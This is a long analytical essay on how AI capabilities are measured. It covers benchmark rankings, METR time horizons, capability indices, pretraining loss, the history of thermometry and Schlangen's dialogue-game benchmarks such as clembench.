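Someone who can check how well a model does a job may not care what ability the model relies on. AI has also improved greatly while researchers disagreed about what its abilities consist of. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) write in *Fairness and machine learning* that dataset creators do not follow a clear theoretical framework or set out to test a specific scientific hypothesis. If the field made this much progress without a theory, we can reasonably ask what a theory would have added.

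### Ranking methods

An engineer choosing between two designs needs to know which works better, and a benchmark can show that without explaining why. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sets out the usual complaints against benchmarks, including that researchers game them and that results transfer poorly to the real world. But Hardt also defends them on the grounds that model rankings are much more reliable than scores.

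The main example is ImageNet, a set of photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors in the ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points, which helped start the deep-learning boom. Researchers later built ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet's size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. The designs that won on ImageNet were therefore better on more than that one dataset, and researchers could establish this without a theory of vision.

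Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, examine how far such reasoning can go. They write it as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions:

| Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The model would do as well on more data of the same kind | The model has not learned from the test items, which are a large random sample |
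| It would do as well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up on related data and with other metrics |
| It is this good at the task in general | The problem, the data and the metric represent the task |
| No model could do much better | The models are varied, the data are plentiful and nothing relevant is missing |
| People should use it for a certain purpose | The rule for choosing it reflects costs and benefits, is fair, and has no harmful side effects |

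On ImageNet, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. These figures are a poor guide to how often models misclassify pictures in general. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on it. About a fifth of the photographs could reasonably have more than one label. The contest allowed for this by counting a model as right if any of its five guesses matched the official label, however wrong the others were. But the ranking of the models stayed the same on the rebuilt test and changed little with other datasets and metrics. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence of which methods are better, but not of how often those methods will be wrong elsewhere.

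In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 sociology contest, contestants submitted 160 models to predict how 15-year-olds in about 4,200 American families were doing, using nearly 13,000 variables from earlier surveys. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. There may have been too few families for so many variables, or the surveys may have missed something, so the low scores don't establish that nobody can predict how people's lives turn out, although some researchers drew that conclusion. In later interviews, researchers met a child whose grades were better than predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

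Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that predictions from the data people usually have will probably be poor. Even the contest's ranking of models was unreliable. When researchers resampled the test data, a model other than the original winner came first at predicting school grades more than half the time.

A decision based on a benchmark also needs information about what errors cost. An energy company might use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, to choose a model for planning how much backup power it needs. The model with the smallest average error would be the wrong choice if it did badly on calm, cloudy days, when a mistake costs the company most.

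Schlangen could accept most of this, since he thought that the claim that one model is better than another needs the least argument. But the ImageNot result concerns model designs that researchers trained from scratch on each dataset. General-purpose models come already trained, and Zhang and colleagues found that their rankings differ more between benchmarks unless all the models first get the same preparation.

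Models are also always ranked on a particular kind of task. ImageNot has different content from ImageNet, but the task in both is to label pictures, and nobody expects the best image classifier to be the best translator. An engineer who judges which other tasks a ranking will hold for is relying on a rough theory of what the tasks have in common. A ranking also cannot show whether the best model is good enough to use.

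### Measuring effects in use

Hospitals and companies mostly want to know whether a system will help them. Reiter (2026), in *Future of NLG evaluation*, proposes that researchers test this directly by measuring the system's effect on figures its users already care about. Ehud Reiter is a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who works on natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computers. He thinks scores on artificial benchmarks are weak evidence of how useful a system will be.

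For example, a hospital could give model-written summaries of patients' notes to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, then compare how much time the two groups spend on paperwork and how many mistakes they make. This would show whether the summaries help, without the hospital having to decide whether the model understands medicine. Reiter also recommends qualitative evaluation, such as interviews and close study of a few errors, and safety evaluation, which covers the worst a system might do rather than its average performance.

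Language researchers rarely do such trials, and sometimes barely mention those they do. Reiter (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Maheshwary, Paul and Sohoney that carefully describes its tests with standard metrics but gives only one paragraph to a trial in real use, which showed significant improvements. Reiter hopes for good progress by 2030 and wide acceptance by 2035.

A historical argument also supports Reiter's position. Reiter (2026) writes in *NLG Evaluation* that researchers in 1990 had close ties to linguistics but did very little formal experimental evaluation. The field is now close to machine learning, and researchers expect experiments. Contact with linguistic theory evidently did not lead to good measurement by itself.

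A well-run trial would be more useful to the hospital than any exam score, but its result applies to one model, one hospital and one way of working. If another hospital keeps its notes differently, or the developer replaces the model six months later, somebody has to judge whether the difference matters, which requires some idea of why the summaries helped. Trial results also go out of date as new models appear, which is Reiter's complaint about benchmark numbers, and trials take much longer to run.

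Reiter suggests that qualitative findings may stay useful after the numbers are obsolete. If they do, it is probably because they concern causes. A hospital might learn that doctors ignore summaries that leave out dates, which would be worth knowing about the next model too. This finding is also a small theory of what makes a summary good. The hospital needs a theory of this kind even to choose what to measure, since time spent on paperwork might fall only because doctors have stopped checking it.

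Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, before a model is released, because a trial in real use would come too late. But to find the worst case, testers need an idea of what could go wrong, since a sample of ordinary cases will seldom include a rare failure.

### One number from many benchmarks

A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing cannot wait for thousands of trials. A single index of progress looks like a good substitute, and it doesn't seem to require dividing ability into parts. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

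The method applies the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

The models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts their capabilities at 0 and 2. The newer model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3. A third model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 4, four units above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

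With this method, estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the calculation used no data on dates or computing power. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI rescales them for readability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since overtaken them, but the two at the top of the index were among the six that fell short in Hong's test of real work.

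The index assumes that all the scores reflect a single capability. In the example, the third model's lead depends on the newer model having the same capability on both benchmarks. If the easier benchmark tests reading and the harder one tests mathematics, the four units have no clear meaning. The general factor makes the assumption workable for many benchmarks, but the assumption can still mislead. Epoch AI also computes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that used the overall index to choose between these two models would pick the one with the lower software engineering score.

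The index also cannot explain why the pace of progress changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but only because of OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Some people attribute this later change to AI agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale training in reasoning caused both. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how the companies trained their models or which abilities improved.

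### Progress in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, on which it succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model six attempts at every task and then fits the curve

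$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7, a model should succeed on half of four-hour tasks and about 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR (2026) acknowledges that the curve is rather rigid. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can shorten the estimated horizon for 80% success even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

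GPT-5 (2025) has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Estimates of how fast horizons grow have also changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about a revised set of tasks, gives METR's old estimate as a doubling every seven months, or about threefold growth a year, and the recent rate as about tenfold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

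*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, and companies have their own reasons to train models for both.

METR names no component abilities, but it assumes that the time a person needs for a task is a good measure of how hard the task is for a model. Its own data show that this measure is rough. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the model had an even chance on every task of this length, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Something other than length therefore makes some of these tasks easy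 for GPT-5 and others nearly impossible.

A company that wants to know whether GPT-5 can do a particular two-hour job would need to know what the job is. METR warns that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and that models do worse on messier tasks than on those with clear criteria for success. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the capabilities METR tracks as "getting harder to measure".

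### Predicting the next word

Pretraining loss depends even less on anyone's view of ability. Developers first train a language model to predict text, before they teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each of the $N$ words, or pieces of words, that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

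In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a dataset from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

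Anthropic replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses whatever a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. The Japanese news page oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes two further objections in Anthropic's reply. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train or test, and a limit on it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage also gives figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

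| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four by loss, and o3 by the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Both measures can be accurate and still give different rankings, because getting better at predicting text is different from improving on the benchmarks in the index. Whoever uses the measures has to say which kind of progress matters for their purpose. Anthropic favours several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, but it can justify the last two only by explaining what it is worried about.

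### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Scientists used thermometers for more than two centuries before they had a good theory of temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes the circular problem that early thermometer makers faced. A thermometer shows how much a fluid has expanded, so they had to know how the fluid's expansion depends on temperature, but testing that seemed to require a thermometer that already worked.

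Early investigators of temperature started from the sense of warmth. People can feel that one thing is warmer than another, and thermoscopes, simple instruments without a numerical scale, mostly matched those judgments. Thermoscopes could also correct the senses, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. Investigators then used them to look for events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling was less constant than they had hoped. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc heated water without dissolved air well above its usual boiling point before it boiled. The temperature of steam was steadier, and instrument makers could mark a scale using steam and melting ice as fixed points.

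Thermometers with different fluids still disagreed by several degrees between the fixed points. De Luc tried to find the best fluid by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and critics doubted this.

In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers with hardly any theory. He assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree even if they differ in irrelevant details. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove they were right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a theoretical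 definition of temperature, which scientists then used to correct gas thermometers. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect measure to build a better one.

This history is probably the best argument against waiting for a theory of reasoning before measuring it. Researchers could build rough benchmarks, find where their results conflict, and improve the benchmarks and the theory together. Schlangen's weaker claim is compatible with this, because Regnault also had to make an assumption, which he stated.

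Benchmarks pass only part of Regnault's test. Rebuilding ImageNet by the same procedure changed models' scores but preserved their ranking, and Paul's rewording of questions also left rankings mostly intact. Benchmarks are therefore more like thermoscopes than thermometers. They can often show which of two models is better, but their scores depend too much on details that should not matter.

Agreement between benchmarks is also weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers. Thermometers with different fluids have different sources of error, whereas many benchmarks share a multiple-choice format and many models share training data. Benchmarks for different abilities also tend to rank models alike, so similar rankings may not show that two benchmarks measure the same ability. Regnault assumed only that there is one quantity to measure, and the separate indices for mathematics and software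 suggest that this assumption is doubtful for AI.

Developers also change their models to suit the benchmarks, whereas using water's boiling point to mark thermometers does not change it. A benchmark that once tracked an ability may therefore stop doing so, and researchers would need a separate check that models are not trained to pass. People's experience of working with models could serve as this check, as the sense of warmth did for thermometers, and trials like the ones Reiter proposes would make it more exact. If a benchmark kept favouring models that did worse in the trials, researchers would have a reason to correct it.

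### Whether stated demands improve predictions

A theory could speed up progress even if progress is possible without one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe. They began with a list of 18 demands that a question can make, rather than inferring abilities from correlations. Eleven are for mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are for knowledge of broad subjects. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much time it takes. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

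Written guides describe each level of demand from 0 to 5 or more, with examples. A puzzle about where somebody will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They defined a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and averaged 62% on the questions used to calculate it. Adding many copies of the hardest of these questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

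Some benchmarks measured something other than what their designers claimed. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required substantial levels of most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate better models from worse ones. The method also gave a more detailed account of progress than a single index can. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length improved in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information.

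Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. Its inputs were the ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that used only the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a Llama model with eight billion parameters that they fine-tuned for the task.

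The table shows how well the programs distinguished successes from failures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Each figure is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predicting from the model's average score alone would get 0.5, because every question would receive the same prediction.

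| Prediction from | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned Llama model, although the program that used them trained in seconds on a laptop processor and the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings helped most on new benchmarks, where evaluators most need a reason to think that results will carry over. The predicted chances of success were also more accurate there, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

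The ratings had a smaller advantage for the models most like today's. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the fine-tuned model. For o1, which reasons at length before it answers, both scored about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues think the battery had too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. All 15 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the questions contained only text, so the results may not hold for current agents.

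It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the list of abilities. Some of it may have come from GPT-4o, which produced the ratings and captures the meaning of a question far better than word embeddings or a small Llama model can. Some of the ratings, such as how unusual a question is or how easy its answer is to guess, have little to do with any theory of ability, and Zhou and colleagues expected these to account for an important part of the predictions. They also found that six of the 19 numbers predicted almost as well as the full set.

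In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o would rate the same questions only for overall difficulty, or on a list of features that aren't recognised psychological abilities. If those ratings predicted success on new benchmarks just as well, the advantage would come from having a capable model describe the questions, and any sensible list of demands might work.

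## Schlangen's own model of understanding and the tests built on it

Zhou and colleagues' list of demands covers many kinds of mental ability. In 2019 and 2021, Schlangen asked other researchers to say what their benchmarks assume. He then drew up a narrower list of abilities for understanding language. His group at Potsdam later built a benchmark of conversational games, which they link to these abilities.

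### What understanding involves

By 2023 the best model on SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tasks, had scored 91.3, above the designers' estimate of 89.8 for human performance. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) writes that either machines now understood language in general or the tasks had missed much of what general understanding requires. Most researchers had settled on the second explanation, and Schlangen sketches what a fuller account of understanding would include.

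Schlangen begins with the situations in which people use language, which differ in how quickly people can respond to each other and how much they already share. Two friends putting up a wardrobe can get by with "no, the other one", because both can see the screws and either can ask at once. Someone writing assembly instructions has to spell everything out for strangers who can't ask. The large benchmarks of the time all tested this kind of written language. Children first learn language by talking face to face with the people who look after them, and learn formal writing much later. Schlangen concludes that a test of general understanding has to include conversation. Leaving it out would matter less if tests of text and tests of conversation ranked models in the same order, which researchers can check.

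His model of what goes on inside a person who understands has five stores of knowledge and four processes that connect the person to the situation. Each of them suggests a test:

| Part | What it covers | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | How words and grammar map to meanings | Swap subject and object, and see whether the answer changes |
| World model | Concepts and common knowledge | Ask what "it" means when only knowledge of materials can decide |
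| Situation model | The state of affairs under discussion | Describe several moves, then ask where things are |
| Discourse model | What the speakers have mentioned so far | Refer back to something with a pronoun |
| Agent model | What each participant knows and wants | Ask what the other speaker already knows |
| Incremental processing | Understanding a sentence while hearing it | Stop halfway and see what the listener expects |
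| Conversational grounding | Making sure that both sides have understood | Make an ambiguous request, and see whether the system asks |
| Incremental learning | Picking up facts and names along the way | Introduce a new term, and see whether the system uses it later |
| Multimodal grounding | Linking words to visible things and gestures | Point at one of two boxes and say "that one" |

"Language model" has a narrower sense here than it usually has in AI. It covers only the link between form and meaning, not everything a system like GPT-5 has learned.

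In one of Schlangen's examples, a ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam". A reader takes "it" to mean the table, but would take it to mean the ball if the material were steel. A wrong answer would not show which part of understanding had failed, because the system might not know that styrofoam is weak, or might know this and still misread the sentence. Schlangen's model is therefore easier to test as a list of what understanding requires than as a claim that those requirements are separate.

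Incremental processing is hard to test in a system that waits for the whole message before it responds. The other processes leave some evidence in a written conversation.

Schlangen also describes understanding as something that happens between people. In a benchmark, a correct answer counts as a symptom of what is going on inside the system, but in ordinary life an answer is also a commitment. If a bank clerk says that a loan application has failed, the applicant can ask why and expect somebody to take responsibility if the reasons are bad. Researchers can test whether a system gives good reasons, but Schlangen doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement. He suggests that language models may be able to model understanding without being able to understand.

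That follows only if taking responsibility is part of understanding. Someone could reply that responsibility lies with the bank, and that a system can understand an application without being responsible for the decision. No benchmark score can settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over what would count as evidence of understanding.

### Why Schlangen turned to games

People who take a language exam have usually spent years using language with others, so the exam measures a specific part of an ability that nobody doubts they have. Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, points out that a computer program has no such history, so a written exam is weaker evidence of its ability. He wants researchers to add tests in which a system uses language to get something done.

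A household robot that helps assemble furniture would be an obvious candidate. It would have to ask which drawer its owner means, interpret "no, the other one", and remember what a torx screwdriver is after being told. But it might also fail for reasons unrelated to language, such as being unable to grip the screwdriver.

Schlangen therefore proposes dialogue games, which are artificial activities with a clear beginning and end in which players try to reach a set goal mainly by producing and understanding language. The designer can set conditions that make particular parts of the model more important. If the players can't see each other's pictures, for example, they have to put into words what they would otherwise take for granted. Typed messages reduce the need to understand a sentence while it is still being produced, and fixed roles reduce the need to keep track of what a partner wants.

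Schlangen himself quotes an old objection to such artificial settings. In the early 1970s, a program called SHRDLU could discuss and move blocks in a simulated world, and seemed to understand what people told it. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1985 that this blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". He argued that SHRDLU did so well only because its world contained nothing that required real understanding.

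Schlangen takes this as a warning not to simplify away the real difficulties. He proposes ordering games by complexity and working upwards, for instance from still to changing surroundings or from typing to speech. This is a more specific version of the curriculum he suggested in 2021. It doesn't fully answer Haugeland, who doubted that any number of steps in a simplified world would lead to the real one. A researcher could test that doubt by checking whether success at the simpler games predicts success at the harder ones.

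### A game of Taboo

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) put the idea into practice in *clembench*, a project led by Schlangen. They had language models play text games such as Taboo, usually cooperating with a second copy of the same model.

A program called the Game Master runs the game. It gives the describer, which is one copy of the model, a target word and a list of related words that the describer must not use. The program checks the describer's clue for those words and passes the clue to the other copy, which guesses. After a wrong guess, the describer gives another clue, and the pair has three guesses in all.

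*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a game played by Llama 3.1 405B. The target was "ugly", and the forbidden words were "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer's first clue described something "not pleasing to the eye", and the guesser answered "eyesore". A strict human referee might have stopped the game there because "displeasing" contains "pleasing", but the Game Master accepted the clue and prompted the describer for another.

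A pair that succeeds on guess $n$ earns $100/n$ points, so the possible scores are 100, 50, 33 and 0. Human players averaged 80.5, which means that people also need a second clue fairly often. If a model keeps breaking the rules, the Game Master ends the game early, and that game doesn't count towards the average, which is called quality. The share of games that the model plays to the end is a separate figure. The overall result, the clemscore, is calculated across all the games in the benchmark:

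$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\text{average \% of games played to the end} \times \text{average quality}}{100}$$

A model that completes 90% of its games with an average quality of 80 gets a clemscore of 72.

Schlangen and colleagues say that a Taboo player has to understand the rules, know the target concept well enough to describe it, avoid certain words, interpret a clue, and combine several clues. These claims are more specific than saying the game requires "language understanding", and most of them could be wrong. To test the last one, a researcher could show the guesser only the latest clue. If the guesser did just as well on its second and third guesses, this version of Taboo would not require combining clues.

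An early result shows why the two figures need to stay separate. In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that GPT-3 completed 29% of its Taboo games and GPT-3.5 completed 69%. The completed games scored 76 for quality with GPT-3 and 72 with GPT-3.5. Multiplying the figures gives 22 for GPT-3 and 50 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's whole lead came from following the rules. GPT-3 may have completed only the easier games, but it would still be badly misleading to read the combined scores as a measure of vocabulary.

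### Scores in 2026

The best scores are now high. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), a study that Schlangen supervised, tested nine models on 14 games in 30 languages. Each model played 400 games in almost every language.

| Clemscore | English | Maltese | Romanian | Average of 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 74.1 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 78.9 |
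| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 64.3 | 50.3 | 58.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 32.7 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 34.2 | 43.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 40.1 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 12.3 | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 16.0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the two at the top, so the English games can probably do little now to separate the best systems. They can still separate lower-ranked models, and size alone doesn't explain the order. Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters but a lower average than Gemma, which has 26 billion. It scores slightly higher than Gemma in English, so its weakness is mostly in other languages.

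A navigation game has the same rules and takes the same planning in Maltese as in English. Mistral's fall from 54.6 to 12.3 therefore suggests that a low clemscore can reflect poor knowledge of a language as much as poor planning or poor reasoning about other players.

Comparisons between languages need some care, though. GPT-5.4 scored 18 points higher in Maltese than in Romanian, but it is unlikely to know Maltese better. More likely, the Romanian version of the games is harder or has faults. Hakimov and colleagues had language models translate the games and correct the translations, and native speakers checked six languages, but not Maltese or Romanian. Some games also use different word lists in different languages. Each model played only one run per language, but with 400 games, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

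### Comparing games with other tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, including Schlangen, compared the games with standard benchmarks in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025). They tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Falcon 3 families. The standard benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The games were Taboo, three versions of the word-guessing game Wordle, and three other games.

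The games separated the models better than the two benchmarks did. The larger Llama model's lead over the smaller one was much greater on most of the games. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, which are about the same size, had similar scores on the benchmarks but very different ones on several games. Momentè and colleagues conclude that greater size fairly reliably improves performance on standard benchmarks but does not guarantee good use of language in conversation.

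Wider gaps are useful only if they reflect the ability the games are meant to test. A model that breaks the rules of a game loses all the points for it, as GPT-3 did, and this can turn a small difference in how well models follow instructions into a large difference in score. The researchers tried to limit the problem by choosing only models that averaged more than 70% on the instruction-following test IFEval. IFEval scores still correlated with scores on each of the five games they analysed, with Kendall's $\tau$ between 0.62 and 0.76. They left two games out of this analysis because the models did so badly at them.

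The researchers also gave the models 11 tests of separate mental abilities. For working memory, a model had to indicate whether the current letter matched the one three places earlier. For emotional intelligence, it read a short dialogue and rated a character's feelings. For theory of mind, it answered questions about what somebody knows, such as whether Mary is likely to be aware that her crisps are mouldy.

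The game Private/Shared is a particularly good check of Schlangen's model because it requires answering nearly the same question as the theory-of-mind test. A language model plays a customer who gives a travel agent the details of a trip one at a time. The Game Master keeps asking the customer whether the agent already knows, say, the destination. Chalamalasetti and colleagues designed the game to test the agent model and conversational grounding, so its scores should correlate with theory-of-mind scores more strongly than MMLU scores do.

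| Correlation ($\tau$) with | MMLU | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatics (irony, hints, metaphor) | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Instruction following | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.14 | 0.18 |

With eight models, correlations of about 0.6 or more were statistically significant. The theory-of-mind result is disappointing, because Private/Shared correlated with that test hardly more than MMLU did, and neither correlation was significant. The related questions about how Mary will behave and whether her behaviour was reasonable fit Schlangen's model better, correlating 0.40 with the game and −0.07 with MMLU, but 0.40 was not significant either. The pragmatics result is worse for Schlangen's model, since understanding hints and irony ought to matter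 more in conversation than in an exam. However, the pragmatics test was multiple-choice, like MMLU, so the shared format may partly explain their correlation.

The near-perfect correlation with emotional intelligence also needs an explanation, because telling a travel agent that one prefers the train involves little or no emotion. Models that keep to a prescribed form of answer may score higher on both tests. When Private/Shared was new, most failed games ended because a model had used the wrong label for the person it was addressing.

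Momentè and colleagues report that tests of reasoning correlated with both standard benchmarks and games overall, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. The evidence for the claim about working memory is very weak, because eight models form only 28 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a $\tau$ of 0.50 means that two tests put 21 of those pairs in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0.62 means about 23. The correlations for MMLU and Private/Shared therefore differ by about two pairs of models.

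The full analysis also covers 77 correlations between the mental tests and the benchmarks or games, about four of which would reach significance by chance even if nothing were related. The researchers call the comparison of social skills speculative because nobody has yet made careful tests of these skills for language models. Their data are too few to refute Schlangen's model, but they don't support its clearest prediction.

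### Whether the model could be wrong

By the standard he set in 2021, Schlangen has done more than most benchmark designers. He names the abilities, says where they come from, and gives a reason for connecting each kind of game to them. He claims that "something like" the parts of his model will be found in any system that understands language in conversation, without claiming that engineers should build those parts in. He calls this claim falsifiable and says what would count against it.

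Brielen Madureira and Schlangen had already tried a suitable method in 2022. They had models follow other people's conversations and examined whether the models' internal representations recorded which facts the speakers already shared. But "something like" is vague. If researchers found no agent model in a system that plays well, Schlangen could say that they had looked for the wrong form, or that the game didn't require one. To rule out these replies, he would have to say beforehand what an agent model should look like and which games need it.

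The links between games and abilities are also too coarse to predict much. The clembench website lists the same abilities, "incremental learning/processing" and "language model/world model", for Taboo and all three versions of Wordle. One version of Wordle adds a clue to the word's meaning, which raised GPT-4's quality score from about 4 to about 50 in 2023. The website's description could still be correct, because two tasks can require the same abilities to different degrees. But to predict which games a model will play badly, the description needs a level for each ability, like the levels Zhou and colleagues gave to each of their demands.

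The headings have also changed over time. Hakimov and colleagues sort the 14 games into five groups and put Taboo and Wordle under "lexical and world knowledge". *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) divides nine of the games into verbal and visuospatial ones, based on psychological theories of working memory and of mental abilities. The groupings don't contradict each other, but a game designer could adopt any of them without changing the rules or scores.

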